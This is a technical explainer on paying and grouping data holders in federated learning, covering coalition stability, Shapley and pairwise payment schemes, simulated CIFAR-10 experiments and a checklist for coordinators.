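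The extra noise had little effect on accuracy in these tests. On CIFAR-10, when holders had similar data, the coordinator that knew the sensitivities reached 77.7% and the one that didn't reached 77.4%. With uneven data, the figures were 68.8% and 68.2%. With very uneven data, the coordinator that didn't know the sensitivities did better, at 50.1% against 44.3%. *JSAM* attributes results like this to the random noise that protects privacy, so gaps of a few points with very uneven data are weak evidence for any scheme. *JSAM*'s largest improvement, up to 15% over schemes that select all holders equally often, came when the coordinator spent very little.

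These payments keep holders honest whatever their sensitivities are, but the coordinator needs F and f to decide how much to buy from each. If it assumes that all sensitivities are equally common when high ones are more common, it will set its virtual costs too high and may buy too little privacy budget. There is no survey of federated learning to go by, so a coordinator would have to estimate this distribution itself before using the method.

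## Dividing the surplus so that no one gains by leaving

If a coordinator that has learned the minimal prices pays each holder exactly that much and keeps the rest, a holder may still leave for another coalition. The minimal price is based only on the choice between joining and staying out, but a holder that is willing to join also compares coalitions. For example, A would get 180 for training with B, and B would get 100. If the coordinator has offered B 105 for training with C, B leaves A to earn 5 more, and a coalition with a surplus of 15 replaces one with a surplus of 80.

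A holder's choice therefore depends on its extra pay, which is its payment minus its minimal price. A holder that stays alone has zero extra pay, and it would turn down negative extra pay because that means an offer below its minimal price. The total extra pay in a coalition cannot exceed the coalition's surplus.

### Which moves count

A hedonic game is a model of group formation in which each player cares only about who else is in its own group. Data holders fit this model if each one's payment depends only on the members of its coalition, but not if coalitions affect each other, for instance by competing for the same customers or for the coordinator's limited computing capacity.

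Written out, Nash stability requires, for every holder i and every other coalition T in the partition:

i's extra pay in its own coalition ≥ i's extra pay in T after joining it

A holder's extra pay must also be at least zero, or the holder would go alone. The test covers only moves by one holder at a time, and it assumes that T must admit the newcomer.

Under individual stability, a move to T counts only if the mover gains and no member of T loses, so in effect each member can veto newcomers. *Computing stable outcomes in symmetric additively-separable hedonic games* (Gairing and Savani, 2015) also describes a version in which the members left behind can veto a departure. Every Nash-stable partition is also individually stable, because vetoes only rule out moves. Under both Nash and individual stability, no holder gets less than its minimal price, since nobody can stop it from going alone.

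### Equal shares

The simplest rule gives every member of a coalition the same extra pay:

| Coalition | Surplus | Extra pay for each member |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 40 |
| A and C | −25 | −12.5 |
| B and C | 15 | 7.5 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 3.3 |

In the best partition, A and B train together and C stays alone. C joins them because its extra pay rises from 0 to 3.3, but the extra pay of A and B then drops from 40 to 3.3 each. A holder alone gets nothing extra, so none of the three gains by leaving, even though the total surplus has fallen from 80 to 10.

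All three together is in fact the only Nash-stable partition under equal shares:

- If everyone is alone, A and B gain by pairing up.
- If A and C are together, both gain by leaving.
- If B and C are together, B gains by switching to A.
- If A and B are together, C gains by joining them.

A right of refusal partly fixes this. A and B would each lose 36.7 by admitting C, so they keep it out, and the partition with A and B together and C alone is individually stable. But the group of all three is also individually stable. A and B can refuse C entry, but they cannot expel it once it is in. A coordinator that starts with everyone in one group and waits for holders to move would therefore stay at a surplus of 10.

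A and B could escape by leaving together, but neither definition covers joint moves. *Stability and Preference Alignment in Matching and Coalition Formation* (Pycia, 2010) studies partitions that no group of members would want to leave together. It describes an argument by Farrell and Scotchmer that such a partition always exists when each coalition shares its surplus equally. The coalition with the highest pay per member forms first. Its members can't earn more elsewhere, so none of them will join a breakaway group. The remaining holders then form coalitions in the same way. In the running example, this puts A and B together and leaves C alone. That partition fails the Nash test because the test lets C join A and B without the consent that a joint move would require.

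Equal shares can also leave no Nash-stable partition. Suppose a large hospital has a surplus of 10 when it trains alone, a small clinic has 0, and together they have 12. A holder on its own keeps its whole surplus, and the pair shares equally. The clinic joins the hospital to get 6 instead of 0, the hospital leaves to get 10 instead of 6, and the clinic joins again. In Hasan's experiments with image data, equal shares led to cycles like this for three of the five sets of holders. The hospital could refuse the clinic, but they would then lose the extra 2 from training together, which an 11 and 1 split would have captured.

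### Paying for what each holder adds

Shapley division pays each holder its Shapley value, the average of what it adds over all joining orders. For A, B and C, there are six orders:

| Order of joining | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0 | 80 | −70 |
| A, C, B | 0 | 35 | −25 |
| B, A, C | 80 | 0 | −70 |
| B, C, A | −5 | 0 | 15 |
| C, A, B | −25 | 35 | 0 |
| C, B, A | −5 | 15 | 0 |
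| Average | 7.5 | 27.5 | −25 |

C would now lose 25 by joining A and B, so it stays out even if no one excludes it. In a pair, each holder is equally likely to join first or second, so A and B still get 40 each when they train together. The partition with A and B together and C alone is the only Nash-stable one.

As Gopalakrishnan, Marden and Wierman (2014) explain in *Potential Games are Necessary to Ensure Pure Nash Equilibria*, Shapley division pays out the whole surplus and, unlike equal shares, guarantees a stable outcome whatever the surpluses are. To use it, the coordinator needs the surplus of every smaller group inside a coalition, and estimating each may take a separate training run.

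Paying each member only what it adds as the last to join takes far less work, but the payments can add up to more than the surplus. A adds 80 to B and B adds 80 to A, so the coordinator would owe 160 out of a surplus of 80. The VCG auction lost money on the same pair for a similar reason.

Another rule pays by seniority, giving each holder the value it added when it joined. *Dynamics of Profit-Sharing Games* (Augustine, Chen and colleagues, 2010) recommends this for teams in which a newcomer adds less the larger the team already is, because nobody's pay falls when others join. It suits A and B badly because the first to join gets nothing and the second gets 80, so each would wait for the other.

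### Payments between pairs

Hasan's 2021 paper and its 2026 successor both use a simpler scheme. The coordinator sets a value for each pair of holders, which can be negative, and pays the full value to both members of the pair whenever they are in the same coalition. A holder's extra pay is then

extra pay of i = sum of the pair values of i with every other member of its coalition

Suppose the pair values are 40 for A and B, −20 for A and C, and −15 for B and C. When A and B train together, each gets 40 extra. If C joined them, A would get 40 − 20 = 20, B would get 40 − 15 = 25, and C would get −20 − 15 = −35. C's total is negative because the coordinator is offering C 25 for work that C won't do for less than 60.

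A stable partition always exists under this scheme, and the proof is short. Define the common total of a partition as the sum of the pair values of all pairs that are currently together, counting each pair once. Now let holder i leave coalition S for coalition T:

1. Pairs that don't include i are together or apart exactly as before, so their part of the common total doesn't change.
2. The common total loses i's pair values with the other members of S and gains its pair values with the members of T.
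3. The extra pay of i loses and gains exactly the same numbers.

The move therefore changes the mover's pay and the common total by the same amount. For example, if B leaves C to join A, its extra pay and the common total both rise from −15 to 40.

Nobody can therefore gain by leaving the partition with the highest common total, because a gain for the mover would raise that total further. Improving moves must also eventually stop. Each one raises the total, so no partition can repeat, and the number of partitions is finite. Economists call a game with such a common total an exact potential game. The argument still works when members can refuse newcomers, because refusals only rule out some moves. A coalition's members will all accept a newcomer if none of them has a negative pair value with it.

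The proof requires both members of a pair to get the same amount. In the earlier example, the hospital loses 4 and the clinic gains 6 by pairing up, so no single number can represent both changes. Gairing and Savani note that a Nash-stable partition may not exist when the two members of a pair get different values from it, and that deciding whether one exists is NP-complete, which in practice means no fast method is known.

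Shapley division has its own common total, and Augustine and colleagues give a formula for it. In the running example, this total is 40 when A and B are together and C is alone, and 15 when all three are together. C would lose the difference, 25, by joining.

The two schemes are closely related. Gopalakrishnan and colleagues prove that any rule that guarantees a stable outcome is equivalent to a form of Shapley division, though the total it divides may differ from the real surplus. Pairwise payments are the Shapley division of a simplified surplus that counts only pair values. The theorem covers rules that must work whatever choices the players have, so a rule outside this family can still work for a particular set of holders, as equal shares did for A, B and C, though poorly.

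### Choosing the pair values

The coordinator pays each pair value twice, so a coalition is within budget if

2 × sum of the pair values inside it ≤ its surplus

In 2021 Hasan chose pair values with a linear programme, a standard kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly when the list of constraints is manageable. It makes the sum of all pair values as large as possible while keeping every coalition within budget. For A, B and C it has many solutions. The table compares two of them, a high-pay schedule and a low-pay one, by the total extra pay that each coalition would cost:

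| Coalition | Surplus | High pay (AB = 40, AC = −20, BC = −15) | Low pay (AB = 10, AC = −12.5, BC = 7.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 80 | 80 | 20 |
| A and C | −25 | −40 | −25 |
| B and C | 15 | −30 | 15 |
| A, B and C | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Both schedules stay within every budget and make the same partition stable. In both, the pair values add up to 5, the most that the surplus of 10 for all three allows. Under the low-pay schedule, C would get −12.5 + 7.5 = −5 by joining A and B, and B would get 7.5 by switching to C, less than the 10 it gets with A.

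With high pay, the coordinator gives A 220 and B 140, which uses up the whole gain of 360. With low pay, it gives them 190 and 110 and keeps 60. The two are equally good in the linear programme because its total includes offers to pairs that will never form, as well as the offer to A and B. Cutting A and B's pair value by 30 leaves this total unchanged if the offers involving C, which C will refuse anyway, rise by 30.

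The budgets limit A and B's value to between 10 and 40. A and C's value can be at most −12.5 and B and C's at most 7.5, so A and B's has to be at least 10 for the sum to reach 5, and the pair's own budget caps it at 40. Hasan's 2026 version lets the coordinator weight some pairs more heavily. For instance, counting A and B's value twice in the sum would raise that value to 40.

However, a coordinator does not have to solve this programme. It could set A and B's value at 1 and the other two at −20. The same partition would be stable, and the coordinator would keep 78 of the 80. Stability depends only on how this coordinator's own offers compare with each other. Pay rises only if there is a rival coordinator or if holders are willing to refuse a low offer.

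At the other extreme, the coordinator could set every pair value to zero. This is within budget whenever no coalition has a negative surplus, but it makes holders indifferent between all coalitions, so every partition is stable, including the worst.

The 2026 version also puts upper and lower limits on each pair value, so that the coordinator can't rely on absurd penalties. To check whether any schedule satisfies the limits, the coordinator only has to set every pair value to its lower limit and check the budgets. If the lower limit were −10 for every pair, the total for A and C would be at least −20, which exceeds their surplus of −25, so no schedule would work. The lower limit for that pair has to be −12.5 or less.

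In general, pairwise payments can't use up every coalition's surplus exactly. Using up the surplus of all three pairs would take pairwise values of 40, −12.5 and 7.5, and the coordinator would then owe the three holders together 70 out of a surplus of only 10. The coordinator must therefore be allowed to keep part of the surplus from some coalitions. *On the Nash Stability in the Hedonic Coalition Formation Games* (2014), a forerunner of the 2021 method, reaches the same conclusion and proves that a division with a Nash-stable partition always exists if payments don't have to use up the surplus.

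### When the total grows and the shares shrink

A merger that raises the total can still leave some members worse off, contrary to Hasan's 2021 claim that every member gains. Suppose two members share 10 equally, and a third would raise the total to 12. If all three share equally, the first two each drop from 5 to 4 and only the newcomer gains.

The mistake in the proof is to treat upper limits on payments as if they were the payments themselves. Hasan had shown that the larger coalition's payments add up to at most the larger surplus, and the separate coalitions' payments to at most the smaller surplus. But a higher limit doesn't mean that the coordinator pays out more, and even if the coordinator did, the increase could all go to one member.

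The coordinator could keep this merger together with a different split, paying the original members 5.5 each and the newcomer 1. But suppose that any two of the three could earn 10 together. Each pair would then have to receive at least 10 in total to have no reason to leave. Each holder belongs to two of the three pairs, so the three holders would need at least 15 in total, and there is only 12 to share. Under any division, some pair would gain by leaving, even though each merger increases the total.

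Ni, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Sustainable Federated Learning Ecosystem*, propose payments for cases where whole subgroups might leave. They use the least core, the division that makes the largest complaint of any subgroup as small as possible. A subgroup's complaint is what it could earn alone minus what it receives. In the example, the least core pays 4 each, and every pair has a complaint of 2. Subgroups have no incentive to leave only if the largest complaint is zero or less, so the example does not support Ni and colleagues' claim that their framework leaves no participant with an incentive to break away. They tested the method on federated detection of network intrusions, where it identified the most important contributors and alliances.

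Equal shares of 4 still pass the Nash test in this example, because a holder that leaves alone gets nothing. Coordinators should worry more about joint departures when holders can talk to each other, as hospitals in a research network can, than when they mostly can't, as with thousands of phone owners.

### How much surplus stability can cost

A stable partition can also fall well short of the highest common total, which the 2021 paper overlooked.

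Suppose two hospitals are in one country and two in another. The pair value is 20 within a country and −5 across the border, and payments use up the surplus exactly. If each country's hospitals train together, all four get 20 and the common total is 40. If all four train in one group, each gets 20 − 5 − 5 = 10 and the common total is 20. The single group is stable even though its total is half as large, because a hospital that leaves by itself drops from 10 to 0. To gain by leaving, two hospitals from the same country would have to leave together.

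The groups that holders end up in can therefore depend on the groups they start in. If all four hospitals begin alone, improving moves lead to the two national pairs, but if they begin in one group, they stay together.

The common total also differs from the total surplus, which is what a coordinator should care about. Hasan connects them like this:

total surplus = 2 × common total + retained slack

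Retained slack is the part of the surplus that the coordinator keeps. Each pair's value is multiplied by 2 because both members receive it. When A and B are together and C is alone, the high-pay schedule gives 2 × 40 + 0 = 80 and the low-pay schedule gives 2 × 10 + 60 = 80.

This equation limits how much surplus a coordinator can lose by insisting on stability. Let M be the partition with the largest surplus and H the one with the highest common total, which is always stable:

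1. The surplus of M is twice its common total plus its retained slack.
2. H has at least as high a common total as M, so the surplus of M is at most twice the common total of H plus the slack in M.
3. Payments stay within budget, so the slack in H is at least zero, and twice the common total of H is at most the surplus of H.

Therefore

surplus of H ≥ surplus of M − retained slack in M

With the high-pay schedule, the slack in M is zero, so H is guaranteed the full surplus of 80. With the low-pay schedule, the guarantee is only 20, although H still reaches 80. A coordinator that keeps more for itself has a weaker guarantee that the stable partition is a good one.

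The limit can't be improved much in general. Suppose there are three holders, D, E and F. D and E have a surplus of 60 together and nothing alone. F has a surplus of 40 alone, all of which the coordinator keeps. F and either of the others have a surplus of 1, and all three together have 62. The best partition puts D and E together and leaves F alone, for a total of 100. Suppose also that the pair values are 30 for D and E and 0.5 for each pair with F. F gets nothing extra alone and 1 extra by joining D and E, so it joins, and they accept because each of them gains 0.5. The only stable partition is all three together, which loses 38 of the 100. The limit allows a loss of 40, and the loss can be brought as close to 40 as one likes by making the 0.5 smaller.

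The coordinator lost 38 here to avoid paying F slightly more than 1 for staying alone. Pairwise payments cannot include such a bonus, because a holder on its own belongs to no pair.

The limit is no help when payments are badly out of line with the surplus. In the earlier example, two holders turn down a joint surplus of 100 because each would lose 1 by joining. The pair's retained slack is 100 + 2 = 102, so the limit guarantees only a surplus of at least −2.

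### Finding the best partition

A computer can compare all 115,975 partitions of ten holders almost instantly once it has the pair values, but twenty holders have about 52 trillion partitions. Finding the partition with the highest common total is NP-hard. *Optimal Partitions in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* (2010) proved the same for the closely related problem of maximising everyone's total pay.

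A proof by Bullinger, Chatziafratis and Shahkar (2025) in *Welfare Approximation in Additively Separable Hedonic Games* shows why the best coalition can be hard to find. Suppose that one hospital has a pair value of 1 with every other hospital. Any two of the others are either compatible, with a pair value of 0, or incompatible, with a pair value of −1 or worse. The best coalition is then the first hospital plus the largest set of others that are all compatible with each other. Finding that set is the maximum clique problem, which is hard even to approximate. For large groups, no fast method can guarantee a total much better than 1/n of the best, where n is the number of holders, unless every problem in the class NP has a fast solution.

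The prospects are better if all the pair values add up to zero or more, as they do for A, B and C. For such cases, Bullinger and colleagues give a randomised method whose average result falls short of the best by a factor that grows only logarithmically with n.

Hasan uses a link to correlation clustering, which sorts items into groups when some pairs belong together and others apart. A partition's agreement score is the sum of the positive pair values it keeps together and the sizes of the negative ones it separates. This score equals the common total plus the combined size of all the negative pair values, which is the same for every partition. In the high-pay schedule, that combined size is 35, so grouping A and B and leaving C alone scores 40 + 35 = 75. The partition with the best agreement score therefore also has the highest common total, and a coordinator can use existing correlation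 clustering methods to find a good one.

It can then let holders make improving moves until nobody wants to move. These moves only raise the common total, so the result is stable and at least as good as the starting point. If the starting method guarantees a fraction α of the best agreement score, then

final surplus ≥ α × best surplus − α × slack in M − 2 × (1 − α) × combined size of the negative pair values

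The four hospitals meet this limit exactly. A single group of all four has an agreement score of 40, compared with 60 for the national pairs, so α is 2/3. The four negative values have a total size of 20, and the best surplus is 80. The formula gives 53.3 − 0 − 13.3 = 40, which is the surplus of the group of four.

The improving moves can take a very long time to reach a stable partition. Gairing and Savani prove that finding any Nash-stable partition, or any individually stable one, is PLS-complete. In such problems, each improving step is easy to find but an enormous number of steps may be needed, and researchers believe that no fast method solves all of them. This is a worst case, and groups of a few dozen holders may settle after a few moves.

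If members can veto departures from their group as well as entries into it, or if both need majority approval, improving moves quickly reach a stable partition. A consortium of hospitals that writes such votes into its contract is easier to keep stable, but a member may be stuck in a group it would rather leave.

### Checking every budget

A schedule of pair values fits every budget if the smallest retained slack of any coalition is at least zero. There is a fast way to find that minimum if the slack is submodular, so that a holder never adds more to a larger group. For any two groups S and T, this means that

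slack(S) + slack(T) ≥ slack(S and T combined) + slack(members in both)

Hasan points out that the slack is certain to be submodular if the surplus is submodular and no pair value is negative.

Submodularity is of limited use here because, if the surplus is submodular, merging two coalitions S and T with no members in common never raises their total surplus. The holders would therefore do best by all training alone.

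Submodular surplus is more interesting when the coordinator can run only a few models, so that holders have to share. In this case, Augustine and colleagues prove that if adding a holder never lowers a coalition's surplus, every Nash-stable partition under Shapley division has more than half of the best possible total surplus. With three holders, it has at least 60%.

The slack can be submodular even when the surplus is not, if the pair values account for all the gains from working together. But in the running example each holder's slack is zero when it is alone, so the inequality rules out positive slack in any coalition. The shortcut would therefore apply to an affordable schedule only if payments used up every coalition's surplus exactly. It doesn't apply to the high-pay schedule, which leaves slack of 15 with A and C and 45 with B and C.

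A small project doesn't need the shortcut, because with ten holders, checking all the budgets takes a fraction of a second once the coordinator has estimated every coalition's surplus.

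## Testing a payment scheme on trained models

Whether a payment scheme is affordable and stable depends on each coalition's surplus, which a coordinator can estimate only by training models. Hasan ran no experiments in 2021 and called for tests with real data. In 2026 Hasan tested pairwise payments on image-recognition models, and the test design is a good one for a coordinator to copy before paying anyone.

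### Fixing the plan in advance

Hasan preregistered the study, which means publicly committing to hypotheses, methods and analysis before collecting any data (Vaccaro, 2026, *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*). Vaccaro worries that when experiments are easy to rerun, a researcher can try many set-ups and report the one that worked. Vaccaro simulated 2,430 reasonable ways to run one experiment on language models, and the results ranged from strongly positive to strongly negative.

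Someone testing a payment scheme has the same freedom, for instance in choosing how much money a point of accuracy earns. Hasan first ran a pilot on handwritten digits to check the code and settle the procedure, and left its results out of the comparisons. In the main study, Hasan kept every set of holders, including those for which the scheme could not work. Few researchers in the field take these precautions, since, as *Reproducibility* (2025) notes, AI publication venues do not require preregistration.

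### Four holders and 1,875 training runs

Hasan simulated four data holders and divided photographs from CIFAR-10 among them. Each holder had between 800 and 3,200 photographs, an upload reliability between 0.60 and 0.95, and its own very uneven mix of the ten classes. For example, one holder might have many ships and hardly any cats.

Each of the 15 possible coalitions of four holders trained a small network for 20 rounds from the same starting point. Hasan used 5 of each coalition's 25 runs to set the payments and the other 20 to check them. The 1,875 runs covered five sets of holders, each generated from a different random seed. Four holders can be divided into coalitions in only 15 ways, so a computer could compare them all and find the best division for the estimated values.

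The tests used the benefit formula based on accuracy and the number of members. The price of accuracy, λ, was 10 in the main setting and 2 in a lean setting with the same costs.

Hasan compared pairwise payments with four alternatives. One of them, IFCA, is an existing method that sorts holders into groups by which of several models fits their data best. These are the results in the main setting:

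| Method | Sets of holders | Mean total surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible partition | 5 | 20.72 |
| Pairwise payments | 5 | 20.72 |
| Everyone trains alone | 5 | 20.12 |
| IFCA with two groups | 5 | 18.23 |
| Everyone trains together | 5 | 15.26 |
| Equal division, best stable partition | 2 | 21.14 |

Pairwise payments led to the best partition for all five sets. That partition was the only Nash-stable one in each set, and holders moving one at a time reached it from every starting point that Hasan tried. They needed 1.5 moves on average and at most four.

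Equal division has the highest score, 21.14, but this is an average over only the two sets of holders for which that rule had a stable partition. In the other three sets, holders kept cycling through the same partitions from all seven starting points. No scheme can score higher than the best partition on the same set of holders.

The perfect score for pairwise payments is only modestly impressive, because in three of the five sets the best partition had every holder training alone, and the payments only had to avoid attracting anyone into a group. In the other two sets, the best partition had one pair and two holders training alone. Pairwise payments therefore beat training alone only because of two pairs, each of which added about 1.5 to a total surplus of around 21.

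### When to federate

The benefit formula shows what a pair has to achieve. With λ at 10, the surplus from pairing two holders is

20 × (joint accuracy − average accuracy alone) − added cost

For each unit of cost that pairing adds, the joint model has to be 5 percentage points more accurate than the two separate models on average. Most pairs in the study did not reach this gain, and putting all four holders together gave 26% less surplus than the best partition.

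*Decision-Focused Federated Learning Under Heterogeneous Objectives and Constraints* (2026) derives a general version of this trade-off. It splits the difference between local and joint training into a gain from learning on more data and a loss from differences in data or goals. The gain is largest for a holder with few records, and the loss is largest for a holder with unusual records. In both of Hasan's sets with a worthwhile pair, one holder had a much lower surplus alone than the others did.

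*Recovering Clinical Utility Under Differential Privacy* (2026) reports that, on heart disease data, the joint model matched or beat the local one at four of five sites. The F1 score, which penalises both missed cases and false alarms, rose by 3.2% at Cleveland and 2.8% at the Hungarian site, where samples were small. At Framingham, the largest site, the two models were within 0.5%. A coordinator would have little trouble recruiting the small sites but might have to pay Framingham.

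Results also depend on when holders compare the joint model with their own. Yashwanth and colleagues simulated holders that accept the joint model only if it beats their own on their own test data. Under standard federated averaging, participation fell below 12% on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar set with 100 classes. The first joint model was poor, so holders rejected it, which left fewer updates for the next one. Requiring all holders to take part in the first five rounds raised the accuracy of federated averaging on CIFAR-10 from 17% to 48%.

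Hasan compared models after 20 rounds, which avoids judging them too early. But 20 rounds may still be too few for large groups, because averaging very different models tends to slow learning.

### When the model earns less

In the lean setting, the screening test ruled out two of the five sets. For the other three, the best stable partition had 22.5%, 18.4% and 3.7% less surplus than the best partition overall.

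Surprisingly, these losses arose because making accuracy less valuable had made grouping more attractive. At the best partition for each of the three sets, retained slack was between 1.2 and 2.3 times the total surplus. The coordinator can keep more than the whole surplus only if it pays some members less than their minimal prices, so each of these partitions must contain a group. In the main setting, everyone trained alone in the best partition for the same three sets.

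To see how, let b be the change in benefit from grouping when λ is 1, and c the change in cost:

- In the main setting, grouping was not worthwhile, so 10b − c was at most zero.
- In the lean setting it was worthwhile, so 2b − c was above zero.

Grouping can lose in the main setting and gain in the lean one only if b and c are both negative, which means it made the models worse but saved money. For example, with b at −0.1 and c at −0.5, grouping loses 0.5 in the main setting and gains 0.3 in the lean one.

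Hasan scored pairs by how much training together improved accuracy, which probably explains why holders refused to form these groups. A pair that saves costs but trains a worse model gets a low score, so its members have no reason to join. A coordinator that expects most of its savings to come from running fewer models should include those savings in the pair values.

Paying data holders more did not reliably help. Hasan also tested a version that raised the upper limits on positive pair values fifty-fold. For the two sets with a worthwhile pair, this cut the coordinator's share of the total surplus from 92% to 52% and from 96% to 54%. But for one of them, it also changed which partition was stable, which lost about 15% of the best surplus.

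### Errors in the estimates

The sign of a pair value decides whether a coalition accepts a newcomer, so a wrong sign does more damage than a value slightly too high or low. Hasan tested two ways of estimating the signs. Validation gain is how much training the pair adds to accuracy on held-out data. Gradient alignment takes less computation and is based on whether the two holders' updates point in similar directions.

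| Method | Correct signs | Bad pairs scored as good | Good pairs scored as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Validation gain, 5 runs | 27 of 30 | 3 | 0 |
| Gradient alignment | 18 of 30 | 12 | 0 |

Hasan treated the signs from the separate set of 20 runs as correct. Every mistake was predicting a gain where those runs showed none, so a coordinator relying on either method would form too many groups.

Other work also suggests that the similarity of two holders' updates is a poor guide to whether they would make good partners. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *PNCS*, tried every pair among ten holders and found that choosing the pair with the most opposed updates improved the model in most settings, because the updates complemented each other. Gwardys, Wojciechowski and colleagues (2026), in *Conflict, Feasibility, Faithfulness, Displacement*, tested a way of averaging that removes conflict between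 updates. It raised accuracy by 0.78 points when 57% of pairs conflicted, but had no detectable effect when 99% did. As training went on, a holder's update also became a worse guide to what would help that holder. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the similarity between the update and the direction that most reduces the holder's own loss fell from 0.85 in the first round to 0.28 in the sixtieth.

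Errors in the estimated surplus also caused the three budget overruns among Hasan's 92 test cases. The two larger overruns came from the fifty-fold version, and the third, of 0.06, came from payments based on gradient alignment. The main version, which held back much more, never exceeded the budget.

Overspending becomes more likely when the coordinator picks the best-looking group. *Valuing Winners* (2026) discusses this problem, known as the winner's curse, in which the estimate for the top-ranked option is too high on average. Suppose two groups are each worth 100, and a test puts each at 90 or 110 with equal probability. The higher of the two results is 110 three times out of four, so it averages 105. A coordinator that pays out the higher result loses 5 on average. With 15 groups, the highest result would almost always be 110.

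Hasan also tested whether chance variation between runs could change which partition was best. This involved drawing 200 new samples from the existing runs, allowing repeats, and finding the best partition in each. In the main setting, the original choice was best in 69% to 100% of the samples, depending on the set of holders. In the lean setting, it was best in 29.5% to 55%. A coordinator with thin margins therefore can't be confident that it has found the right groups after five runs each, even if it has compared every partition.

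More runs reduce only the errors that vary from run to run. Geimer, Fiz Pontiveros and State (2026) note in *FedRandom* that holders' contribution scores also change with the rule for combining updates. Their method picks a rule at random in each round and averages the scores over 30 runs. Across 324 simulated scenarios, individual scores varied less than those from a set of fixed rules in 94% of cases, and the averages were closer to the truth in 85%. However, they defined the truth as each holder's share of the data, which ignores data quality.

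Small details of the set-up can matter as much as the scheme. On a set of pet photographs, a gain of 0.52 points shrank to 0.07 when Gwardys and colleagues changed a setting that had left a fifth of the training data unused. They also found that fixing the random seed doesn't make training on graphics processors repeatable, because the order in which updates arrive changes the rounding.

### What the simulation leaves out

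Hasan chose four holders so that a computer could check every coalition and partition. The results are therefore weak evidence of how the method would perform with forty hospitals, where the coordinator would have to estimate most values without training. Hasan also tested only one task and one degree of unevenness in the data, and used a benefit formula with assumed prices.

The costs were also assumed, and the coordinator knew them. If holders could hide their costs, the coordinator would also have to pay them an information rent. A rent of 1.5 would cancel out the average gain from the two worthwhile pairs.

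All the data holders were simulated. They knew exactly what each coalition would pay and switched whenever another paid even slightly more. A hospital wouldn't change partners for a tiny gain, which makes real groups more stable than simulated ones. But a hospital can also refuse a good offer because it distrusts the coordinator or a fellow member.

### A checklist for coordinators

A coordinator can run most of these checks on public or simulated data before it recruits anyone, and repeat them with real holders in a small pilot:

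1. **Write the plan down first.** Fix the costs, the value of accuracy and the rule for choosing groups before seeing results, and keep a record of pilot runs.
2. **Use the real set-up.** Test with the averaging rule, number of rounds and software that the project will use, and check that repeated runs with the same settings agree.
3. **Measure training alone.** This gives each holder's starting point and may show that no group is worth forming.
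4. **Check the signs of pairs.** Ten holders have 45 pairs, so five runs for each pair and each lone holder make 275 runs. At Hasan's pace this takes under an hour and a half, although it can miss groups of three that are useful only together.
5. **Repeat the closest calls.** Resample the results and spend further runs on the partitions that keep changing places.
6. **Value the chosen groups again.** Use fresh runs to set the payments, because the runs that picked the winners overstate their value.
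7. **Keep a reserve.** Suppose repeated tests put the expected loss of A and B between 0.23 and 0.27. At 0.27 their gain is 330 and their surplus 50, so the coordinator should promise them at most 50 in extra pay, even though its best estimate of the surplus is 80.
8. **Try worse conditions.** Recalculate the stable partition with a lower value for accuracy and higher costs, and see whether the payments still fit the budget.

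## Paying partly with access to the model

In Hasan's experiments, every data holder was paid in money. Hospitals and banks usually join because they want the model, so access to it is part of their pay. Some value access more than it costs them to join, so they would pay to take part.

### Members who pay to join

Suppose A, B and C are clinics that want a model for their own use, and each values a model at 100 divided by its loss. They keep their own models whether or not they join. If all three train together, the loss is 0.25, so the joint model is worth 400 to each of them:

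| Clinic | Value of own model | Value of joint model | Communication cost | Most it would pay to join |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 400 | 25 | 175 |
| B | 125 | 400 | 15 | 260 |
| C | 100 | 400 | 10 | 290 |

When the coordinator sold the model and paid for data, it did best to leave C out, because C's data didn't improve the model A and B could train together. Now C gains more than anyone else from the joint model, so it is worth admitting as a customer even if it never trains.

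Wang, Khan and colleagues (2023), in *A Framework for Incentivized Collaborative Learning*, describe a platform on which clinics pay to join in this way. Wang, Le and colleagues (2024), in *ICL*, set out the procedure in four stages:

1. The coordinator announces a pricing plan, and each clinic decides whether to join.
2. The coordinator picks some of the members to do the training.
3. Those members train a model together, and every member receives it.
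4. The coordinator charges each member according to the plan and the improvement achieved.

A clinic joins if

expected value of the joint model − value of its own model − price ≥ 0

The price can be negative, in which case the clinic receives money. Wang and colleagues suggest a low price for members that train well, a medium price for those that only receive the model, and a high price for those whose updates make it worse. Clinics see the plan before training starts, so it can keep out those that expect to make the model worse, whereas dividing the gains after training comes too late to do so.

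The framework assumes that the same improvement is worth the same amount to every member. A large hospital would use the model on far more patients than a small clinic, so a real coordinator would need to value the improvement separately for each.

### Free-riding on the finished model

If every member gets the joint model regardless of what it contributes, each has a reason to let the others do the work. Karimireddy, Guo and Jordan (2022), in *Mechanisms that Incentivize Data Sharing in Federated Learning*, gave an early analysis of how far this can go. Their holders value accuracy directly and pay for each sample they collect:

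net benefit = accuracy − cost per sample × own samples

Suppose four holders each pay 0.001 per sample, and a model's accuracy is 1 − 2 / √samples. A holder on its own stops at 100 samples, where one more would raise accuracy by about 0.001. If the four share a model, they also stop at 100 samples in total, because no holder would gain enough from another sample to cover its cost. If their costs differ slightly, the cheapest holder collects all 100 and the others collect nothing.

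Karimireddy and colleagues apply this to a law that would make self-driving car companies share their data. Each company would collect less data itself until it was using about as much as before, so the law would have almost no effect.

Their remedy is to tie the accuracy of the model that each holder receives to its contribution. In the example, a holder would receive:

- a model trained only on its own data, if it contributes up to 100 samples
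- a model that gains slightly more than 0.001 in accuracy for each sample beyond 100
- the full joint model, once it contributes 235 samples

Each extra sample up to 235 is now worth contributing, so every holder contributes 235 and receives the full model. The threat of a worse model motivates them, but the coordinator never has to carry it out.

| Arrangement | Samples per holder | Total samples | Accuracy | Net benefit per holder |
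|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each trains alone | 100 | 100 per model | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| Everyone gets the joint model | 25 on average | 100 | 0.80 | 0.775 on average |
| Accuracy tied to contribution | 235 | 939 | 0.93 | 0.70 |
| Best for the four holders | 63 | 252 | 0.87 | 0.81 |

The remedy collects more than nine times as much data as unconditional sharing, but the holders end up no better off than if they had trained alone. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that this always holds when the coordinator knows the costs. The whole gain from collaboration goes into a more accurate model, which benefits the people who use the holders' products. That may suit a regulator that wants safer cars, but a group of hospitals designing its own rules would prefer the option in the last row.

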